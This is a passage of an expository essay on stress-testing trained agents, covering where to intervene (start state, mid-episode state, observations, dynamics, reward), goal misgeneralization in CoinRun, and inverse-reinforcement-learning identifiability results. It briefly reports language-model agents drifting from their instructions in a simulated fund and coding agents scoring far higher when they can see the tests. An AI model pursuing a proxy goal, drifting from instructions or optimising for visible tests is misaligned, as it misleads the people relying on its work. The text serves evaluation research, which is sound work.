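# Choosing where to intervene when stress-testing trained agents

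## Trained agents and the five places to intervene

A trained agent is a computer program that chooses actions one after another, and that learned how to choose them through practice instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The standard example is a system that plays video games, but robot controllers and language models that operate software tools are also trained agents. They are usually trained by reinforcement learning. The agent acts, the result gets a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-reward behaviour more likely.

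High reward in training shows that an agent can handle the situations it was trained on, but not what it would do in other situations or what it is trying to bring about. Stress-testing investigates both by changing something in the agent's circumstances after training and observing what it does. The choice of what to change matters because some changes reveal the agent's aims, while others only make it fail.

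### The loop between agent and environment

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) use very little notation in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. $S$ is the set of possible environment states, and $A$ is the set of actions available to the agent. The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ describes the environment's dynamics by giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. $R$ is the reward function. An episode begins in one of a set of start states $S_0$, and the policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

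Most agents never see $s$ itself. A game-playing agent gets pixels and a robot gets camera images. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, therefore include an observation function $O(x \mid s)$, the probability of observing $x$ when the true state is $s$. That true state is the latent state. One turn of the loop then runs as follows:

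1. The environment is in latent state $s_t$.
2. The agent receives an observation $x_t$, which $O$ generates from $s_t$.
3. The policy picks an action $a_t$ on the basis of $x_t$.
4. The environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ according to $T$.
5. The reward function scores the step.

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

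Testers normally work with a frozen policy, one that no longer learns. If the agent kept learning during the test, a change in its behaviour might come from the new training rather than from the agent the tester set out to examine. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) allows policies that take in the whole history of the current episode, so a frozen agent with memory can still adjust to an unfamiliar level while playing it. Freezing also has a practical advantage. Witty and colleagues treat the trained agent as a standalone entity, whatever data went into it, and an outside evaluator with access to the training environment but no training records can do the same.

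### Five edits to one agent

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a version where the coin is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent sees only pixels, and its only reward is 10 for touching the coin, which ends the episode. In these levels, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor either. Going right is a proxy goal, meaning an outcome that coincided with reward in training and that the agent may pursue instead of the intended one.

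The simplest edit is to change the starting conditions before the agent moves. The tester builds a level with the coin somewhere in the middle, or with the agent in a different spot, and lets the episode run. The rules of movement, the drawing of the level on the screen, the reward for the coin and the policy all stay the same. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin this way, and the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

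A tester can also edit the state mid-episode, for example by pausing the game halfway through an ordinary level, moving the coin to a platform behind the agent, and resuming. This leaves the rules and everything that happened before the pause unchanged. Schott and colleagues distinguish two times at which an edit can land. If it lands after the agent has chosen its action but before the action takes effect, the agent acts for one step on an out-of-date observation. If it lands between the end of a step and the next choice, the agent observes the new state before it has to act, which is a fairer test of what goal the agent is pursuing. They classify both as altered dynamics, since from the agent's side the world failed to follow its usual rules. But a one-off edit is worth treating separately, because the old rules apply again once it is over and whatever the agent learned about them is still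 true.

In an observation edit, the tester changes the picture the agent receives. Software between the game and the agent paints over the coin or draws a second coin where none exists. The level, latent state, dynamics and reward don't change.

Dynamics edits, by contrast, change what actions do. The level starts as it did in training and the screen shows it accurately, but jumps might reach half as high, or the agent might pass through the wall at the end, as in one of the tests by Langosco and colleagues. Witty and colleagues treat altered rules as a matter of transfer learning, separate from generalization proper. Their caution is fair, because an agent that learned one jump height has no particular reason to manage another.

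The last place to intervene is the reward signal. Suppose the tester changes the reward to 10 for touching the end wall and 0 for the coin. This has no effect on the CoinRun agent, because its frozen policy receives only pixels, not the reward. Schott and colleagues leave reward changes out of their survey for this reason, since the reward function is used only during training. Other agents do receive a reward signal during use, for instance through a score counter on the screen or a memory of earlier rewards, so changing the reward can affect what they do. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that when the reward differs between levels, the policy often needs some indication of it, because otherwise no single policy could do well on every level.

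The division into five slightly refines those the field already uses. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) lists four components that can vary between training and test: the initial state, the dynamics, the reward function and the observation function. Work on deliberate attacks tends to use coarser divisions. For example, *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts earlier attacks into those on observations and those on dynamics.

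Researchers have not used the intervention points equally. Of the 55 test environments in the 2021 survey, 42 vary the state, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics, mostly because rearranging or recolouring a level takes less work than building a simulator with adjustable physics. Of the 55, 34 vary several things, which makes their results harder to interpret. If an agent fails when the level, the colours and the task all change together, the tester learns little about which change caused the failure.

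### Changing the world and changing the picture

Moving the coin and painting a false coin can produce nearly the same image, but they are very different experiments. In the loop above, an observation edit replaces $x_t$ with $x'_t$. The policy's action then depends on $x'_t$, but $T$ still operates on the true state $s_t$. As Schott and colleagues point out, the edit can therefore affect the rest of the episode only by changing what the agent does. If the agent presses the same buttons with the coin painted over, the episode unfolds as it would have without the edit, given the same random events. A change to the state or the dynamics can alter the episode even if the agent's actions stay the same.

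If an agent only ever runs right, lifting the coin onto a ledge above its path drops its score from 10 to 0, though the agent may still press exactly the same buttons. The move changes the relation between the agent's behaviour and the reward. A tester who looks only at scores will therefore record a large effect on an agent that behaved as before.

The two edits also differ in what counts as a correct response. When the coin really moves, the best route changes, and an accurate image shows the agent where to go. When the coin is false, the best route stays the same, but the agent may have no way of knowing that. A perfect coin-seeker would run straight to the false coin, so the detour should not be counted as a lack of skill, although it is decent evidence about what the agent was looking for.

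Witty and colleagues also distinguish editing the latent state from editing only the observation. Their test game, Amidar, is a Pac-Man-like maze in which the player earns points the first time it travels along each line segment. In one of their tests, the game starts with a single segment already filled in. This changes both the picture and the game itself, which is one segment closer to completion. Colouring the same pixels without changing the game would leave that segment still to do. Most edits to the latent state also change the observation. The exceptions are changes to things out of the agent's view, where a poor response may only mean that the agent had no way to detect the change.

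### Goal, skill or belief

Suppose the coin now sits on a ledge in the middle of the level, and the agent finishes at the right-hand wall with a score of zero. Three different failures could produce that score. The agent's goal may have been to move right rather than to get the coin. It may have had the goal of getting the coin but been unable to make the jump. Or it may have had both the goal and the skill to get the coin, but failed to recognize it on the ledge because it had only seen coins beside a wall.

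Langosco and colleagues focused on the first two. They use the term "goal misgeneralization" for when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in conditions that differ from training. They contrast this with capability failures, where the agent stops doing anything sensible. This kind of capability failure is brittleness, in which the agent loses its competence after a change that a capable agent should handle.

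An agent's beliefs also make its behavior harder to interpret. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a person who walks through a small grid of restaurants and takes a longer route than necessary to a Vegetarian Cafe. The short route passes a Donut Store, so the detour might be a way of avoiding temptation, or it might be random error. But if there is also a Noodle Shop that is closed today, the walker may have wanted noodles and not known about the closure.

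The method treats an agent as a bundle $\theta$ of properties: its utilities, its prior beliefs, the way it discounts the future, and how noisy its choices are. Bayes' rule then gives each bundle a probability, $P(\theta \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$. The actions alone don't determine the walker's preferences, because the same route can be explained by different combinations of preferences and beliefs. If the walker was confident that the Noodle Shop was open, the route is most plausible when noodles rank high, but if the walker didn't believe it was open, the route is equally plausible whether the walker loves or hates noodles.

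Weak planning can mislead in the same way. In another of their examples, the agent picks the donuts two times out of three, but the model still assigns a probability of 0.59 that it prefers the Cafe, because the agent may have given in to nearby temptation. Under a model that leaves out this weakness, the agent appears to prefer donuts. A probability of 0.59 is far from certain, but if temptation did cause the donut choices, counting outcomes would have given a confident wrong answer.

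An agent can have a skill and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with toy blocks. Most of the models were reasonably good at estimating a block's height from noisy measurements when that was the whole task. They did much worse when the estimate was one step in building a tower, often because they took too few measurements. A tester who saw only the tower results might have wrongly concluded that these models couldn't estimate height well.

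A tester can try to rule out mistaken beliefs as the explanation for an agent's behaviour by showing the agent everything. Partly for this reason, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a complete text map of a grid and asked it to walk to a goal square. When models could see only part of a grid, they had backtracked so much that the researchers found it hard to tell poor navigation from a lack of commitment to the goal. Even with the full map, the researchers could decode only a coarse version of the grid from the model's internal activity, with approximate positions for the agent and the goal. The model's moves broadly fitted this decoded map. An agent that is shown everything can evidently still have the facts wrong, and some wrong turns that seem to come from bad aims or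 bad navigation may be sensible given the agent's inaccurate internal map.

### The same five points in a language-model agent

A language-model agent also works in a loop. It reads text, calls a tool such as a search engine or payment system, reads the result and continues. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) write this loop in the notation above. The latent state holds what the user really wants, how each tool really works and whether each service is running. The observation is the prompt, the list of tools and the tool results so far. An action is a tool call, and the transition is what happens when the tool runs.

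| Intervention point | In the coin agent | In a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions | Layout of the level, position of the coin | Task and instructions |
| Mid-episode state | Coin or agent moved during play | Inherited transcript |
| Observations | Picture on the screen | Tool outputs, as the agent reads them |
| Dynamics | Jump height, solidity of the wall | What the tools actually do |
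| Reward signal | Points for the coin | Visible tests or scores |

The fit is good but not perfect, because the coin agent has no input that specifies its goal, whereas a language model gets its goal from the instructions. Careless editing of the first row therefore changes the goal itself. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) guards against this. It removes, adds or falsifies information in one place at a time (the user's request, the written procedures, the carried-over context or the description of the tools), and a separate model then checks that the original goal is intact and that there is still at least one way to achieve it.

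An inherited transcript is partly state and partly observation. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had one model run a simulated investment fund for 30 steps, during which it strayed from its instructions, and then had another model take over for ten more. The stated goal, to maximize profit, stayed the same. The second model inherited both a misleading record (observation) and a portfolio full of the wrong shares (state). Even if it read the record correctly, it would still have to sell those shares.

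The distinction between tool outputs and what tools do needs the most care, because the agent usually learns what a tool did only from its output. In ordinary software, the two don't always match. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) traces 61 of 335 failures to feedback, including reports of success, that reached the agent before the program on the screen had finished updating. Zhou and colleagues intercept an agent's first tool call and return an error, such as a timeout, instead of the result. They class this as a change to the dynamics. That label hardly matters for a search query, but for a payment it matters a lot whether the money moved before the error message arrived.

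Labels in this literature need checking against what the tester did. The "reward" category in the same benchmark consists of misleading tool names and descriptions. Under the definitions here, these are observation edits, because the agent reads them and the scoring doesn't change. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) uses a purer observation edit, in which a software layer renames the tools the agent sees and translates its calls back before they reach the environment. But the agent must also write the new names, so the test also affects how it acts.

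Visible tests are the closest thing a coding agent has to a reward it can see. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to rebuild a software component as a reusable library and scored every attempt on the same 222 tests. In some runs the agent could run the tests while it worked and see which ones it passed, and in others it had no access to them. The instructions about the tests also differed, but the task was the same. The agents that ran the tests all scored 221 or 222, while those without access scored between 148 and 189. In one run with access, the agent never ran the tests and scored 161, so, as with the coin agent, a reward signal that never reached the policy had no effect.

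## When behaviour in altered environments can identify a goal

Moving the coin separated two goals that the training levels had kept together. Inverse reinforcement learning studies the general problem of inferring which reward functions would make an observed behaviour optimal. Its theorems give exact conditions under which an agent's behaviour in altered environments reveals its reward function, but they rely on an assumption that a frozen policy often violates.

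### Why one environment is not enough

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on a condition that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000. Suppose each state $s$ carries a reward $R(s)$. Let $T_a$ be the table of transition probabilities when the agent takes action $a$, and $T_\pi$ the table when it follows its policy $\pi$. The discount factor is $\gamma$, between 0 and 1. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$ and in every state,

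$$(T_\pi - T_a)(I - \gamma T_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

The term $(I - \gamma T_\pi)^{-1} R$ lists, for each state, the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy. Multiplying that list by $T_\pi$ gives the expected value of the next state under the policy, and multiplying it by $T_a$ gives the expected value if the agent deviates to $a$. So the condition is that the agent would not gain by switching to another action in any state.

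An observer who knows the dynamics and the policy can treat these inequalities as constraints on $R$. The constraints are linear, so the rewards that satisfy them form a region with flat sides, which is usually large. The region always contains $R = 0$, because all behaviour is equally good when every reward is zero.

Amin and Singh illustrate the problem with a small grid in which the agent takes the shortest path to a square x from every square. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that another square, y, is also worth something, though less than x, and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path allows it. Both rewards produce the same behaviour in this grid, but moving the walls distinguishes them. In one altered grid, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. If the other squares are worth nothing, that choice implies $R(y) \ge \gamma^7 R(x)$,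 so for $\gamma = 0.8$, y is worth at least a fifth of x.

What an environment can reveal about an agent's goal depends on which outcomes its layout lets the agent trade off. The agent's behaviour in the CoinRun training levels could show that it valued reaching the coin and the wall together, but not how much it valued each. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) contains a general theorem of this kind, in which the ambiguity about the reward depends on how the features of possible trajectories can differ. In its example, a reward learned in the first of two environments works in both, but one learned only in the second can fail in the first.

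### Ambiguity that experiments can remove

Some of the ambiguity is only in the scale and zero point of the rewards. Doubling every reward doesn't change the agent's choices. Neither does adding the same constant to every state's reward, since each row of $T_\pi$ and $T_a$ sums to 1 and the constant cancels in the difference. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) therefore describe the same preferences. Adding a constant is only guaranteed to preserve choices if the agent receives it everywhere, including after the episode ends. In a game where touching the coin ends the rewards, a bonus for every step of play would be a reason to avoid the coin. Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity representational unidentifiability, and they remove it by rescaling every reward function so that the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1.

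They put the all-zero reward in the same category. No experiment can exclude it, because an agent with that reward is indifferent and might do anything. So they require a method to identify the reward correctly only for agents that prefer some outcomes to others.

They call the remaining ambiguity experimental unidentifiability. It occurs when two rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but no such environment has been tried yet. Each new environment adds inequalities, and the true reward has to satisfy all of them. Their main theorem shows that if the experimenter can set the dynamics freely, a number of experiments proportional to $\log(d/\epsilon)$ is enough to identify the reward, where $d$ is the number of states and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance on the scale from 0 to 1.

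The method is easiest to see with three states. Suppose the agent likes A best and C least, so that $R(A) = 1$ and $R(C) = 0$, and the experimenter wants to know $R(B)$. The agent starts in B. One action keeps it there. The other is a lottery that sends it to A with probability $p$ and to C otherwise. The lottery is worth $p$ on average, so an agent that takes it reveals that $R(B) \le p$, and an agent that stays reveals that $R(B) \ge p$. The experimenter sets $p$ to the middle of the interval still open and repeats. If the true value is 0.3, the choices go like this:

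| Choice | Chance of A | The agent takes | Interval left for R(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | the lottery | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | B | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | the lottery | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | the lottery | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 5 | 0.2813 | B | 0.2813 to 0.3125 |
| 6 | 0.2969 | B | 0.2969 to 0.3125 |
| 7 | 0.3047 | the lottery | 0.2969 to 0.3047 |

Seven halvings leave an interval of 1/128, or about 0.008, so any value in it is within 0.01 of the truth. (Six would do for an experimenter who reports the midpoint.)

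This is the second stage of Amin and Singh's algorithm in slightly different notation. They write the lottery in terms of $\alpha$, the chance of the worst state, so $R(B) = 1 - \alpha$ when the agent is indifferent. The example skips their first stage, which identifies the best and worst states through a knockout tournament. In each experiment of that stage, the agent chooses between staying in one state and moving to another. For three states, this adds two or three experiments.

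The outcomes in this construction are permanent. Once in A or C, the agent stays there, and "taking B" means staying in B for good. Both options then give reward at every later step, so the discount factor doesn't affect the comparison and the observer doesn't need to know it. The tests can also run in parallel, because a single environment can offer a lottery in every state, each with its own odds. With 100 states, it takes about seven experiments to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven to place all the others to within 0.01. The observer does, however, have to see what the agent would do in every state, not only in those it visits.

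Few experimenters can change an environment so that a button press leads to a lottery over arbitrary states, and Amin and Singh call the idea unrealistic. They also tested a more limited experimenter who could only add walls to a 10 by 10 grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With one maze, even the best of many attempts misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5. After 25 mazes, each chosen greedily to eliminate as many candidate rewards as possible, the largest error averaged 0.27. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner who actively selects the dynamics can recover a transferable reward at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of dynamics available.

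### When two environments suffice

A perfectly optimal agent reveals which action it prefers, but not how strongly. An agent that sometimes picks its second choice reveals more, if the observer knows how the agent's error rate depends on the reward it would lose. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) assume an agent that maximizes reward plus a bonus, with known weight $\lambda$, for varying its actions. Such an agent sometimes takes every available action, with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's value. In their setting, rewards may depend on the action as well as the state.

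Even this is not enough in a single environment. Cao and colleagues prove that one can pick any function $v$ over states and find exactly one reward that produces the observed policy and has $v$ as its value function:

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, v(s').$$

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ rewards to find. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1, so $n$ degrees of freedom remain. They remain because an action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for where it leads, and the policy reflects only the sum of the two. Researchers call the terms containing $v$ potential shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions. It also shows that, with fixed dynamics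 and starting conditions, the reward can take any value in states the agent never reaches.

A second discount factor can help distinguish whether an agent takes an action for its immediate reward or for where it leads. If the agent cares less about the future, an action that is attractive only for where it leads becomes less appealing, while an immediately rewarding action stays attractive. Changing the dynamics works similarly, because it changes where the action leads. Cao and colleagues show that policies for the same reward in two such environments determine that reward up to an additive constant, unless some non-constant shaping term for the first environment is also a shaping term for the second. The known $\lambda$ fixes the reward's scale.

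That condition is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. For two environments with transition tables $T^1$ and $T^2$ and discount factors $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, stack one row of blocks for each action. The reward is recoverable up to a constant exactly when

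$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2n-1.$$

There are $2n$ unknown values, $n$ for each environment, and the missing 1 is the constant that no behaviour can reveal.

Fairly modest differences between environments can satisfy the condition. Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward on a grid of 100 squares using two environments, one in which moves sent the agent to a random neighbouring square 40% of the time and one in which they did so 20% of the time. Changing only the discount factor also worked. When a tester has to estimate the transition tables from data, small errors can make a matrix that falls short appear to have the full rank. Rolland and colleagues derive a safety margin for this case.

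If part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does, the reward stays ambiguous no matter how many environments are tested. In the paper's example, an agent may prefer windy days, but if nothing it does affects the wind, its choices never reveal that preference. I don't think this matters much for stress-testing, which is concerned with what an agent tries to bring about.

Predicting behaviour in a new environment also doesn't require fully recovering the reward. In a windy grid, watching four agents under four different wind patterns never identified the reward, but any reward that fitted the behaviour of all four gave the right behaviour under new wind patterns.

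### What happens with a frozen policy

All these theorems assume that the agent acts optimally, or optimally apart from the known randomness, in every environment the experimenter builds. A frozen policy learned its behaviour under the old dynamics and may be unable to detect the new ones.

A policy may have the same action probabilities in each state before and after the change. If the two environments also meet Cao and colleagues' condition, the only solution is a constant $v$, and their formula reduces to $r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$ plus a constant. This reward is highest for the actions the policy takes most often in each state, so the recovered "goal" is to do whatever the policy usually does. It fits the data perfectly and even predicts the policy in further environments, but it describes the agent's habits rather than an outcome the agent is trying to bring about.

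Failures of the lottery test are harder to notice. Suppose an agent always presses the right-hand button. If that button starts the lottery, the agent accepts every gamble, and after seven rounds the experimenter concludes that B is worth almost nothing. If the button instead keeps the agent in B, the experimenter concludes that B is nearly as good as A. The answers can't reveal the mistake, because every possible sequence of seven answers is consistent with some value of $R(B)$. A sensible control is to run each choice twice, swapping the buttons the second time. An agent that prefers B will change buttons, provided it can tell which button does what.

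Some frozen policies come closer to meeting the assumption. An agent that trained on thousands of mazes and can see the walls has learned to respond to new layouts. These theorems therefore apply more safely to visible changes of layout than to hidden changes in the dynamics. Visible changes still do not settle the coin case. If an optimal agent ran past a coin within easy reach, that would show the coin was worth little or nothing to it, but the real agent may have failed to recognize the coin.

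*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse is in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, so heading right gets the cheese 70% of the time and heading left 30%. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or makes the ice so bad that the mouse usually slips, these figures swap, and a mouse that wants cheese and knows about the change should head left.

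A further step distinguishes what the mouse wants from what it only uses to get it. The experimenter gives the mouse cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. If it still adjusts, it cares about the position itself. The same step would work for an agent that may want either coins or walls.

This test allows retraining, and most trained agents need it to pass. Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent uses changes that the system can adapt to, for instance because they persist over many episodes of learning, rather than changes in one episode after learning has finished. They compare a trained policy to a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before, so it isn't an agent on its own. The thermostat together with its designers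 is an agent, because they would have built it differently for such a heater. Similarly, they count the reinforcement-learning process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

This makes the definition awkward to use for finding proxy goals. Retraining the coin agent on levels with the coin in new places will push it towards the coin, because the reward is for reaching it. The adaptation shows the goal built into training, which the tester already knew, but not what the original frozen policy was pursuing when it ran past the coin.

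An agent can sometimes adapt to a changed environment without retraining. Kenton and colleagues note that one can simply tell a person that an action now has different consequences. A language-model agent can also read such a notice while its weights stay frozen, and an agent with memory can discover the change by trial and error within an episode. Similarly, Rolland and colleagues note that their theorems would apply to a single expert in a changing environment as long as it adapts. The tester therefore has to show separately that a frozen policy detects the change and can still act competently under it.

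### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

So far the observer has known the dynamics and has assumed that the agent knows them too. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) still assume that the agent chooses optimally, but the observer no longer knows the agent's model of the world. The observer does know what the agent is maximizing and can assume that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment.

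Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure varies. Its designers want to use it on patients who also take a second drug, which holds blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on every frequency in the training data. Under the first, treatment 1 would help 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 would help 20%. Under the second, treatment 1 would help 40% and treatment 0 would help 80%. An AI with either model would have behaved identically in training, so we can't tell from its behaviour there which treatment it will choose for the new patients.

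They also prove exactly when the record can exclude a choice. In this simple case, let $z$ be the blood pressure that the second drug produces, let $Y = 1$ mean a good outcome, and let $P_1$ and $P_0$ be the training frequencies under each treatment. The smallest advantage that the AI could believe treatment 1 to have is

$$P_1(z, Y=1) + P_0(z, Y=0) - 1.$$

If this number is positive, the AI will not choose treatment 0. Here it is $0.4 + 0.2 - 1 = -0.4$, and the corresponding figure for treatment 0 is $-0.8$, so neither treatment can be excluded. Only 40% of the training patients had blood pressure $z$, so the first two terms could not have added up to more than 0.8, whatever the outcomes. In this example, training behaviour can exclude a treatment only if the condition that the intervention imposes was already common in training.

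Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds tighten if the observer also has data from environments where someone has already fixed some of the relevant variables, and the agent understands those environments. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, the agent's behaviour in training can't rule out any decision. The same is true if the agent has adopted a proxy goal and the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the intended goal. But if outcomes that are good by the intended measure are also good by the proxy at least 90% of the time, the two bounds are $-0.64$ and $-0.82$, only a little worse than before.

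These limits are a good reason to test the AI in the altered environment instead of extrapolating from training, but they also affect how to interpret the result. If the AI picks treatment 0 for the new patients and they do badly, it may still have wanted them to recover but believed the second model.

A tester who tries to learn the agent's model of the world first may not be able to determine it from the agent's actions. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, studies the reverse problem of inferring the dynamics from optimal actions when the rewards are known. Even optimal actions for every possible reward on states and actions leave the dynamics undetermined. When all transition probabilities are positive, a family of alternatives with $n(n-1)$ dimensions fits equally well for $n$ states. For 10 states and 4 actions, that is 90 dimensions out of 360. All members of the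 family give the same differences in value between actions, for every policy and every reward, but their transition probabilities differ.

Rewards that depend on the next state as well as the current one reveal much more than rewards that depend only on the current state. Batra proves that they almost always allow the dynamics to be recovered completely, as long as at least one state offers a real choice. Such a reward works like a bet. The tester rewards the agent if an action leads to one particular state, penalises it if the action leads to another, and watches whether it prefers that action to a safe alternative. Because the rewards are known, the agent's choices reveal the probabilities. Amin and Singh's lottery does the reverse, using known probabilities to find out what the outcomes are worth.

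This method works only if a tester can give the agent new rewards and the agent acts on them optimally. The coin agent would need retraining for each bet. An agent that takes its goal from written instructions is a better candidate, but only if it fully adopts each new goal. Batra's proofs also require knowing the optimal actions for every reward in the class, and it is still an open problem how much a finite set of tasks would reveal.

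## Telling a wrong goal from a loss of competence

A tester often doesn't need to know an agent's exact reward. When a change to the environment lowers the agent's score, it helps just to know whether the agent is still pursuing some goal or has lost competence. Researchers have proposed several ways to decide this from the agent's behaviour, but these methods classify some cases differently, including agents that could no longer have reached the intended goal and agents that consistently perform badly.

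### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two explanations of the same behaviour: the system is either a device, which turns inputs into outputs by some rule, or an agent, which does whatever best serves some goal. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that describing a thing as having beliefs and desires is justified when it helps predict the thing's behaviour. It helps a lot with a Go program, whose play mostly fits the short description "it wants to win" even though its network is an enormous list of numbers. It doesn't help with a falling stone, because Newton's laws already predict the path.

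Langosco and colleagues built their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this comparison. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. The agent mixture averages over possible reward functions $R$, and the device mixture averages over possible policies $d$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

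The $\eta$ terms are prior weights. Under this definition, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the test and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average over its test trajectories. Bayes' rule then gives the likely goals: $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R\mid\tau)\propto p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$.

They tried the definition on a 20 by 20 grid, where any accessible square could be the goal. Their model agent takes a best step towards its goal with probability $1-\epsilon$ and a different step otherwise, and they averaged over all values of $\epsilon$ so that clumsy agents would fit too. Their devices respond only to the kind of square in front of them, so a device can follow a rule like "turn when you meet a wall" but can't head for a particular corner.

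| Behaviour | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Loses competence | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Langosco and colleagues scripted these behaviours rather than training agents to produce them. The third imitates an agent that has memorized a single route. It moves at random for up to 50 steps, but if it reaches the route, it follows that route to the end. Because the behaviours were scripted, the table shows that the method sorts known cases correctly, but not how often trained agents behave in each of these ways.

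A smaller negative log-likelihood means a better prediction. If the two explanations start out equally probable, the probability of an agent is

$$p(\text{agt}\mid\tau)=\frac{1}{1+e^{L_{\text{agt}}-L_{\text{dev}}}},$$

where each $L$ is the corresponding entry in the table. For the misgeneralizing policy, the difference is $14.1-30=-15.9$. The agent explanation makes the trajectory about eight million times more probable, so the posterior is 0.9999999, which the table cuts to 0.9999. For the policy that lost competence, the difference is 3 and the formula gives 0.047, not 0.0674. Rounding can explain the mismatch. A posterior of 0.0674 needs a difference of about 2.6, and entries of 71.8 and 69.2, for example, would round to 72 and 69.

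Neither explanation predicts the third row's trajectory well. Guessing blindly among four directions for 50 steps gives a negative log-likelihood of $50\ln 4\approx 69.3$, about the same as the device mixture. Orseau and colleagues got a similar result from 100 random moves, where the device explanation scored 141.6, the agent explanation 144.1, and blind guessing would have scored 138.6. Their method still gave the device a probability of 0.92, because it compared only those two explanations. A tester should look at the likelihoods as well as the posterior, since a high probability for "device" may only mean that neither explanation fits.

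Inefficiency alone isn't enough to classify an object as a device. In another of their examples, the object took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, and the agent explanation was still strongly favored. An object that turned whenever it faced a wall was classified as a device, although an onlooker might have said it wanted to avoid walls.

The method is hardly usable as a calculation outside small grids. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a sensible prior over goals is hard to write down and that the calculation soon becomes intractable. For CoinRun, they instead counted how often the agent died, got stuck, or missed the coin and reached the end of the level.

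### Whether the agent could have reached the intended goal

An agent that runs expertly past a coin on a ledge too high for it to reach meets the definition above, because its reward is low and its behaviour looks goal-directed. But its goal may have been to get the coin, and it may have run past because it detected that the coin was out of reach.

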